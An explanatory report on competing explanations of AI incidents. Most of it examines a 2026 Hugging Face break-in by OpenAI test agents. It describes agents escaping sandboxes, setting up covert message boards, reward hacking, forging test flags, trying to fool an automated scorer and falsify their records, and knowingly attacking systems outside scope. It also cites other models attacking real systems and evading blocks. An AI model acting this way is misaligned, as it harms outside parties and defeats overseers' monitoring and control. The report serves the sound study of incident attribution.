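# Misalignment, misuse, bug, negligence or foreign adversary: what a serious AI incident would be blamed on

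## What are the competing explanations of an AI incident?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event where the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition covers such harm whether it results from a careless design, a malicious user or a crashed server.

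Some legal definitions are less neutral about the cause of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. Under one of them, in California's law SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes a frontier model (one of the most capable kind) deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company that attributed such an event to a software fault could conclude that this clause doesn't apply, so the choice of explanation can matter within days.

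People are likely to explain a serious AI incident in one of five ways: the model was misaligned, somebody misused it, the software had a bug, a company was negligent, or a foreign adversary was behind it. The terms "misalignment", "misuse" and "bug" come from engineering, "negligence" from law, and "foreign adversary" from national security.

### The technical terms

An AI model is a program that has learned from data to turn inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. An AI agent uses a model to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks of many steps and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A coding agent reads and edits programs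 and runs commands, so its errors can do damage directly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and left it unusable by making unintended changes.

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and permissions in which developers run a model as an agent. Many researchers call it "scaffolding", the word the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for an agent's tools and the code that connects them to the model. A harness can itself fail, for instance by not showing a coding agent all the error messages it needs to fix a fault. It can also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation of 750 tasks in which the design of the agent affected safety more than the choice of model did. So when an agent does something harmful, blaming the model is a guess until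 somebody has tried the same model in a different harness.

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend and to have the goals and values they intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses means that its developers did not intend and would not approve of.

Reward hacking is a common form of misalignment. Developers train and test models by scoring what they do, and a model hacks the reward when it earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, which are small checks that each part of a program works.

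The plan was visible in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Investigators value this text, but it may not show the model's real reasons. Training can also make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led them to hide bad behaviour. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

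### What each explanation asserts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a scheme close to part of this list. It sorts risks mainly by who has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and nobody in the category called mistakes. It also includes structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. The researchers designed the scheme for choosing safeguards rather than assigning blame, and negligence and foreign adversaries are not among its headings.

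The misalignment explanation is that the system itself was pursuing the wrong goal, or pursuing the right goal by unacceptable means. Good evidence would be a plan to evade a rule in the system's chain of thought, an attempt at concealment, or a recurrence of the behaviour when investigators rerun the model in another harness with no attacker present. The explanation is weaker if the behaviour disappears once engineers repair the harness, or if the agent had no way of knowing that its action would do harm. For example, Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

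Definitions of misalignment also vary widely. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm, although they use "know" loosely enough to include a bias that the model has merely absorbed. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) goes much further and calls a system misaligned whenever its traits differ from those workers would have preferred, such as when it is imaginative but they wanted it to be practical. It examined 482 cases, each a task that an AI performed in a reported incident, and found misalignment by this standard in 378 of them. Safety researchers who warn of misaligned AI usually mean something far narrower, so a headline citing that figure would be misleading.

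Misuse means a person used the AI system to do harm, or in a way its provider forbids. Prompts and account records are the obvious evidence to check. If they show an ordinary request, and investigators find nothing hostile in the material the agent read, misuse does not explain the incident.

Prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that somebody else's agent will read, is hard to classify. Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the *user* intends, and the outsider is not the user. The broader definition, a person using the system to do harm, does cover the outsider and is more natural for deciding whom to blame.

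A bug is an ordinary technical fault, such as a coding error or a misconfigured network, that one can describe without mentioning the model's goals. The best evidence for a bug is that the fault produces the same harm with a different model or with no model. The bug explanation looks weak if the agent had to search for the fault and then exploit it, because the fault doesn't explain why the agent did so.

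Negligence means that an organisation failed to take the care a reasonable organisation would take against a foreseeable harm. It can be true alongside any of the other explanations. Earlier warnings, silenced alerts and missing safeguards that competitors already use all support a charge of negligence. The charge is weaker if nobody could have foreseen the harm, or if the organisation did what careful peers do. Casper and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", which makes negligence somewhat plausible in general. That can't prove negligence in any one case, since a method may exist and still be too new or too costly for a reasonable company to have adopted.

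Foreign-adversary attribution is the claim that a hostile state or its agents caused the incident. It is usually a special case of misuse or attack. Its supporters would point to servers, code or methods that match a known group, or to intelligence reports. Matching traces are only weak evidence if anyone could have rented the servers or faked the code or methods, and the claim is false if no outsider was involved.

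Different records help test different explanations. According to Ezell and colleagues, user prompts and outside material, such as web pages, help identify causes in the agent's surroundings, while design documents, change logs and harness logs help identify causes in the system. They consider the model's reasoning and actions relevant to every kind of cause. Without such records, people tend to stop at the first cause they see. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, gives "the chatbot hallucinated" as an example of stopping too early. Poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or a badly written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can be the underlying cause, and each needs a different fix.

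### Causal frames

Where people stop tracing the causes of an incident is partly a political choice. In a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a public problem only once people see it as the result of human action rather than fate. Political actors therefore compose causal stories. They describe a harm, attribute it to somebody's conduct, and on that basis claim the right to have government stop it. Stone sorted these stories by whether anyone directed the action and whether anyone intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, gives hurricanes as an example of accidental causes, and companies that chose profit over controlling pollution as an example of intentional ones. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with an unintended result, as in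 carelessness. A cause is mechanical when nobody directs the action at the moment of harm, and a device or routine carries out what somebody earlier set it to do. A company in trouble will tend to call the harm an accident, and its accusers will blame intent or carelessness.

Four of the five explanations fit Stone's scheme fairly well. A bug is close to an accident, negligence is inadvertent, and misuse and foreign attack are intentional. Misalignment fits badly because it involves what looks like purposeful action by something that isn't a person. It fits only loosely in the mechanical category, because the machine was not carrying out what anyone wanted. This may make it harder to persuade the public that misalignment caused an incident.

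Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, described how such stories work inside a text. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that framing means picking out certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient" (noticeable), so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. His main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 percent took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option, equally accurately, as 400 deaths, 22 percent took it.

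A causal frame is an account of an event that treats one of its causes as the one that matters, and so suggests who is to blame and what should be done. When different actors promote different frames for the same event, the result is a framing contest. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) formalises the same idea. It defines a political narrative as a causal model that links actions to consequences and includes only some of the other variables. Two people can therefore agree on every fact but explain the event differently because they include different variables. The model also assumes that the public favours hopeful narratives. If that is right, an explanation that comes with a promising remedy has an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

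### Who did it, why, and who is to blame

Actor attribution means establishing who or what carried out the harmful actions, while causal explanation means establishing why. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, identifying OpenAI's agents as the intruders did not establish why they broke in.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, shows the same gap on a small scale. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot was clearly the system that leaked the data, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or may have told them apart and complied anyway. The public advisories don't include the information needed to determine which failure occurred.

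Cause and blame are also distinct. A but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* applies this test to whether an incident would still have occurred if the AI had been practical and not imaginative. Any event has many but-for causes, and for an AI incident these usually include the electricity supply and the decision to buy the agent. Blame requires something more, such as an intention to harm or a neglected duty.

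### One incident, five culprits

In a hypothetical incident, a hospital network uses a coding agent to maintain its scheduling software. An outsider sends in a support ticket with a hidden instruction to clear the appointments table. The agent's own instructions require staff approval for any deletion. The agent writes in its chain of thought that waiting for approval would delay closing the ticket, then deletes the records through a maintenance script that doesn't check for approval.

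The script works only because a configuration error by the harness supplier gave the agent's test account access to live records. Six weeks of appointments disappear. The nightly backup had stopped two months earlier, and nobody noticed because the hospital's IT department had switched off the backup alarm after a run of false alerts. Investigators later trace the ticket to a server that a foreign intelligence service once used.

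| Explanation | A true sentence | Culprit | What the sentence omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent evaded a rule that required staff approval. | The model and the developer that trained it | An outsider planted the instruction. |
| Misuse | An outsider planted an instruction to delete the records. | The outsider | The agent had a rule against obeying it unapproved. |
| Bug | A configuration error opened live records to a test account. | The harness supplier | The error did no harm until the agent used it. |
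| Negligence | The hospital had switched off its backup alarm. | The hospital's managers | The missing alarm deleted nothing. |
| Foreign adversary | The ticket came from a server that a foreign intelligence service once used. | The foreign state | Other people may have used the same server. |

Without any one of the ticket, the evasion or the configuration error, the records would have survived, so all three are but-for causes of the deletion. With the alarm on, the agent would still have deleted the records, but staff would have repaired the backup weeks before and could have restored them. Whether the hospital's choice about the alarm caused "the incident" therefore depends on whether the incident is the deletion or the permanent loss, and a lawyer for the hospital and a lawyer for its patients will describe it differently. The server's history is weak evidence of who the outsider was,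 and is not a further cause of the deletion or the loss.

Engineers could test some of these explanations. They could give the agent harmless tickets, and if it still evaded approval, the case for misalignment would be stronger. They could also put a different model in the same harness. If that model also deleted the records, suspicion would shift towards the harness and the planted instruction. These tests would not show whether the hospital acted unreasonably when it silenced an alarm that kept going off for no reason. That depends on what its staff knew about the backups and on what other hospitals do.

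## How was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face explained?

Between 16 July and 26 August 2026, people gave at least seven explanations of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most were at least partly true. The two most detailed came out on the same day and disagreed about what the agents were trying to achieve.

### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software from a shared internal server running a product called Artifactory, and they got out through that server.

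The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access through the Artifactory server and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this around that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

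On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

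Within a day agents had found another way onto the internet, and they soon had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating on the board by 13 July. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them analyse about 1,300 transcripts during six days on its premises.

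The compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used login credentials leaked online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its production machines, gain administrator-level control over parts of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from accessing a single machine to having control across several groups of machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

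About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and that it says it never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards, including filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. No system monitored the agents' chains of thought during the test. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

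Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The staff contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials because of the break-in, so the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face this that day and the public on 21 July.

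### An unknown attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" controlled by an unknown party. The company had good evidence that the intruder was an AI agent, because its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and used an AI model to reconstruct from it what the intruder had accessed and when. They did not know which model the intruder was running, but guessed it was either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an openly downloadable one that had none. They reported the matter to law enforcement.

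Both guesses implied misuse. Press coverage was similar. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case on 20 July as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Later reports confirmed that agents had done the hacking with little or no human direction, but no malicious operator was behind them. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the absence of an operator alone, because the prompts and chains of thought were at OpenAI. Its own logs recorded what the agents did, and a criminal's agents might have produced much the same logs.

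### Rogue models, or models cheating on a test

OpenAI's disclosure identified AI models as the intruders and offered a motive. OpenAI (2026) wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", a test they were taking. They had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and had broken in to get them so they could cheat.

Headline writers supplied the word "rogue", which does not appear in that statement, and some attributed the idea to the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* on 22 July, and NPR ran the nearly identical *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* a day later. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". He compared the agent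 to a student who escapes from a locked room and breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

Experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word for the model's behaviour. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but rejected any suggestion that the model had developed malicious goals. He thought hacking another company was plainly an unacceptable way to finish the task.

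At this stage everyone was relying on OpenAI's short summary. The transcripts later supported Hobbhahn's view. Wijk and colleagues found that the task instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw, and that agents often wrote in their chains of thought that they were exceeding those limits. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and "peers [were] doing it". A few agents held back, including one that declined to join what it called malicious activity and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

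This also counts against a milder version of the cheating explanation. On 29 July, after Hugging Face published a technical account of the intrusion, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It quoted Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face staff behind that account, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well have been right that the agents did not set out to cause damage, but their own reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that they did not recognise what they were doing.

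### Human decisions, and the charge of publicity

Other critics thought the focus on the models was a distraction. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing the attack as an AI acting on its own shielded OpenAI from some of the criticism. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, adding that the system had followed its instructions. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, made a similar complaint in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, paraphrasing the companies' message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

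The argument resumed in August, after OpenAI's staff presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference. A commentary on WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, called the incident a human failure to control the agents. It blamed OpenAI for not fully specifying which methods were acceptable and for letting agents with separate tasks cooperate.

Cools and Klingebiel had little information in July beyond OpenAI's admission that it had reduced the safeguards. Security specialists could say more about the design of the test. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents in a sandbox did not need access to a server that could fetch things from outside, since someone else could put the necessary packages in a read-only store. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that OpenAI should already have been monitoring each agent's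 whole sequence of actions, which he considered a standard precaution.

Evidence also suggested that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. The Stack found a 1 July talk in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and seize control of the machine they were running on. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had received warnings about its training approach after earlier tests.

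OpenAI's August report largely supported these critics on the main point. It showed that staff had seen the message board in May, traced an alert to it in June and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

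Two of the critics' specific claims were less accurate. Cools was wrong that the agents had simply followed their instructions, unless one counts only the general instruction to hack something. The WeLiveSecurity article was wrong that OpenAI had allowed these agents to cooperate. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but it had trained its models to work together in other settings. It thinks this training probably led the agents to cooperate.

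It is less clear whether the human failings amount to negligence. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who previously worked at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that the field had run such tests for years, but he also thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely. A lawyer could use the first remark to defend OpenAI and the second to attack it. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks worse than the original design, because by then the company had an alert and knew which agents had caused it.

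Some readers saw the break-in as an ordinary security failure with an unusual intruder. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identified the intruder's speed and autonomy as new, and recommended familiar remedies such as isolating code and limiting what each credential can do. OpenAI had emphasised a previously unknown flaw in the Artifactory software. Without some flaw of that kind, the agents would probably have stayed contained. But the flaw is a weak explanation on its own, because OpenAI had blocked one set of flaws on 5 and 6 July and the agents had found a way round the repairs by 8 July. If engineers had fixed the second flaw in advance, the agents would presumably have looked for another.

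The most cynical explanation was publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought the story "a little too clean", since OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration. Their evidence was OpenAI's statement, which gave them some support. Its title presented the incident as a partnership, and the text included a warm quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

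Neither Hutchins nor Ceylan claimed that the companies had faked the break-in. That claim would be hard to reconcile with Hugging Face calling in law enforcement before it knew who the intruder was, and with OpenAI later publishing details as embarrassing as the decision of 27 June. Hutchins's more serious charge was that OpenAI had recklessly run models with weak guardrails, poor isolation and too little monitoring. The August report supports much of the factual basis for that charge, but it can't show how far marketing shaped the wording of the July statement.

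### OpenAI's August finding

On 26 August OpenAI gave a fuller explanation. It called the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post OpenAI published the same day, described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The developer itself adopted the misalignment explanation, although it also listed failures of security, monitoring and incident response.

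The case for misalignment rests on records from training as well as from the test. OpenAI's researchers reviewed millions of past runs and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed its clock, and was rewarded for that too. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

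These findings support the word "misaligned" but make "outlier" harder to defend. If training repeatedly rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by forbidden routes, an agent that did so during a test was doing what it had learned to do. Improvised message boards had also been appearing since May, in work unrelated to ExploitGym. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server.

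Some evidence supports OpenAI's explanation. In July, the company reported finding no other activity of comparable severity or scale. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems it should leave alone while taking ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100.

That result is preliminary, but it suggests that the same models would have been far less dangerous in a different setting, which makes OpenAI's choice of setting an important cause too. The models' behaviour is still a cause, because the agents in July already had instructions about which methods were legitimate and worked hard to get round them. The break-in may have been unusual in scale but driven by fairly common behaviour.

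### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues published on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen its report, and came to a different view of the motive. In their account, the agents did not mainly want the answers, because they could already produce them. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could generate the flag for any task without solving it, and one agent confirmed that the method worked by comparing a generated flag with a real one.

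The agents held back from submitting their flags because they had wrongly concluded, from the published paper on ExploitGym, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag by the wrong route. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, including ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* pointed out that the agents were hiding from a check OpenAI had never switched on. They could have submitted the flags on the first night and passed.

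To measure motives, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
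| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agents had to pick one primary motive for each, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

These percentages are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's records to copy a solution, or to see how the scorer had treated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, assigned the labels. The investigators noticed it adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The labels were also based on chains of thought, and can be no more reliable than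 those.

The broader finding is better supported because it doesn't depend on the labels. Agents that can already generate every flag have little reason to break into a company to steal them. They might still want a genuine solution to show the scorer, which would explain why so many expressed interest in solutions. But many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

OpenAI's own report also describes models trying to tamper with their records to hide how they had obtained a flag. But it concludes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and it classifies the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the usual press account of agents stealing exam answers was mistaken, and described the attack as an elaborate cover-up.

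Both versions are reward hacking. Stealing answers breaks the rules of a test, but studying the examiner in order to deceive it is more worrying because it works against people's ability to check on the model. This reading has limits, since both OpenAI and the outside investigators found that the agents almost always aimed their deception at automated checks rather than at people.

### What remains in dispute

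Nobody in the dispute now denies that OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, or suggests that anyone at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI and its critics agree that it ran the test with reduced safeguards and monitored it too weakly. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended, and then only with Hugging Face's help.

The main factual dispute is about motive, and OpenAI and the outside investigators have left it open. It is also disputed whether the behaviour was exceptional. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question, along with how the behaviour arose in training, so no outsider has checked the "outlier" finding. Some OpenAI researchers told Wijk's team that the models had shown a general tendency to build improvised message boards since at least May.

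The exact prompt is missing too. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits it, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about it. Wijk and colleagues described the instructions but did not reproduce them in full. If the wording was looser than their description, Cools's claim that the agents did as they were told would be more plausible.

People also disagree about which cause deserves the most attention, and more records might not settle that. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot", meaning an event short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against larger risks. The SANS commentator drew lessons "older than the headline" about credentials and isolation. The record supports both views. The agents got out through ordinary security holes that OpenAI could have closed, and many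 kept going after writing that their actions were out of bounds.

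## Why do real incidents not fit one category?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to be willing to break the rules of their test, and they had to find a way out of OpenAI's network. The attack would have failed if either condition had been missing, so both are but-for causes, and the but-for test gives no reason to call one of them "the" cause. People still pick one, in fairly predictable ways.

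### How people choose one cause

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people treat whatever is normal in a setting as background and call a departure from it the cause. A building fire started by a dropped cigarette also needs oxygen, but people blame the cigarette because oxygen is normally present. In a factory where engineers keep oxygen out of a process for safety, people could naturally blame a fire on oxygen that leaked in.

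What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. In another of their examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while an international food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves.

Hart and Honoré also gave deliberate human acts a special status. When somebody freely and knowingly does harm, people tend to stop tracing causes at that person. They see the burglar as the cause of a theft, for example, and the unlocked door as background. This habit is hard to apply to AI agents. People who see the July attack as a deliberate act will stop at the model and treat OpenAI's lapses like the unlocked door, while those who see it as the output of a machine will go on to the people who built it and set it running. Courts have their own tests for where to stop.

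The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe reported an experiment with a similar pattern in *Cause and Norm* (2009). Participants read about a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch its battery at once. The designers meant only the black wire to touch the battery, but one day both wires touch it. Participants tended to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although the two wires contributed equally. Hitchcock and Knobe argued that people more readily imagine correcting something abnormal than removing something normal. They thought this habit was useful because it draws attention to things that people could sensibly change.

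Experts on AI incidents disagree about which cause to blame because they differ on what is normal. Many security engineers assume that any program might turn hostile, so they see an attacking agent as almost normal and treat a route out of the sandbox as the fault. Many AI safety researchers assume that any large network has undiscovered flaws, so they consider the flaw normal and try to explain the attack.

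These expectations can also change. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. If such events become common, people may see rule-breaking agents as normal and blame whoever failed to contain them. Fewer people would then blame misalignment, even without any new evidence about the models.

### Removing one condition at a time

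The answers in this table are estimates based on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators published, because nobody has rerun the July attack with a single condition changed.

| Condition removed | Would the break-in still have happened? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The models' tendency to cheat | Probably not | Agents that stopped on noticing that an action was out of bounds would not have attacked. |
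| Impossible tasks | Perhaps, on a smaller scale | Most of the agents' discussion concerned tasks no model had solved, but other agents have broken rules on ordinary tasks. |
| A reachable internet | No | The agents could not have contacted Hugging Face. |
| Missing monitoring | Perhaps, but probably for less time | An alert would have come before the breach, but staff would have had to act on it. |
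| Hugging Face's failure to escalate its own alert | Yes | The intruders were already at work, though staff might have removed them sooner. |

Internet access is the only condition that can confidently be called a but-for cause of the break-in, and only if it is described broadly, as any route to the internet. The agents could not have left without one. Any single flaw may not be a but-for cause, because OpenAI's failed repairs in early July suggest that fixing one flaw would not have stopped them.

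Removing the models' tendency to cheat leaves the question of what they should do instead. A model that quietly gave up or one that reported the broken task would have spared Hugging Face, but only the second would have told OpenAI that its test was faulty. Swapping one of OpenAI's models for another might not have been enough. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI agents' rule-breaking by two Georgetown University researchers, notes that agents running on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol separately copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

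The evidence about impossible tasks is weaker than it looks. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the tested models had never solved any of the 198 tasks, which doesn't prove that the tasks were impossible. Isolating this condition would require comparing solved and unsolved tasks under the same safeguards.

An obstacle in an ordinary task can prompt this behaviour too, not just an impossible hacking task. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite research by Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, on agents that had data-retrieval tasks. In one case, a security service blocked an agent from downloading a dataset from an Australian health agency. Minutes later the agent probed the agency's site for a security flaw. The probe failed, and the agent then fetched the same public file from a server that the agency used before publication.

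OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards used in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident. But detection only helps if somebody responds, and the June alert had not stopped the run. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's security software linked the early signs into a single attack but did not rate it serious enough to page the on-call team.

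The intrusion would not have gone as far without that missed alert, but hardly anyone would say that Hugging Face caused the attack on itself. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue more generally that a victim who could have prevented harm did not necessarily have a duty to do so. A list of but-for causes shows where people could have intervened, and some of those people did nothing wrong.

### Changing the harness, then the model

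Two sets of experiments come closer to a real test, because developers changed part of the arrangement and measured the result.

OpenAI's product harness and system prompt reduced its models' tendency to attack off-limits systems more than a hundredfold, with no change to the models themselves. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that these were several changes made together in one context, so the result does not show which one caused the fall.

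A hundredfold fall can still leave some risk. If it had applied directly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. This is only an illustration, because the agents recruited one another and those seven might have recruited nobody. But Anthropic found that even a single agent can do real damage.

Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises built by a partner company. Each incident involved one copy of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Anthropic's product safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.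 It then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to get into a real security company's database.

When Anthropic recreated its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs and newer models in about 30 percent, so the choice of model clearly mattered. The information a model had about its target also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company, but took its ability to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

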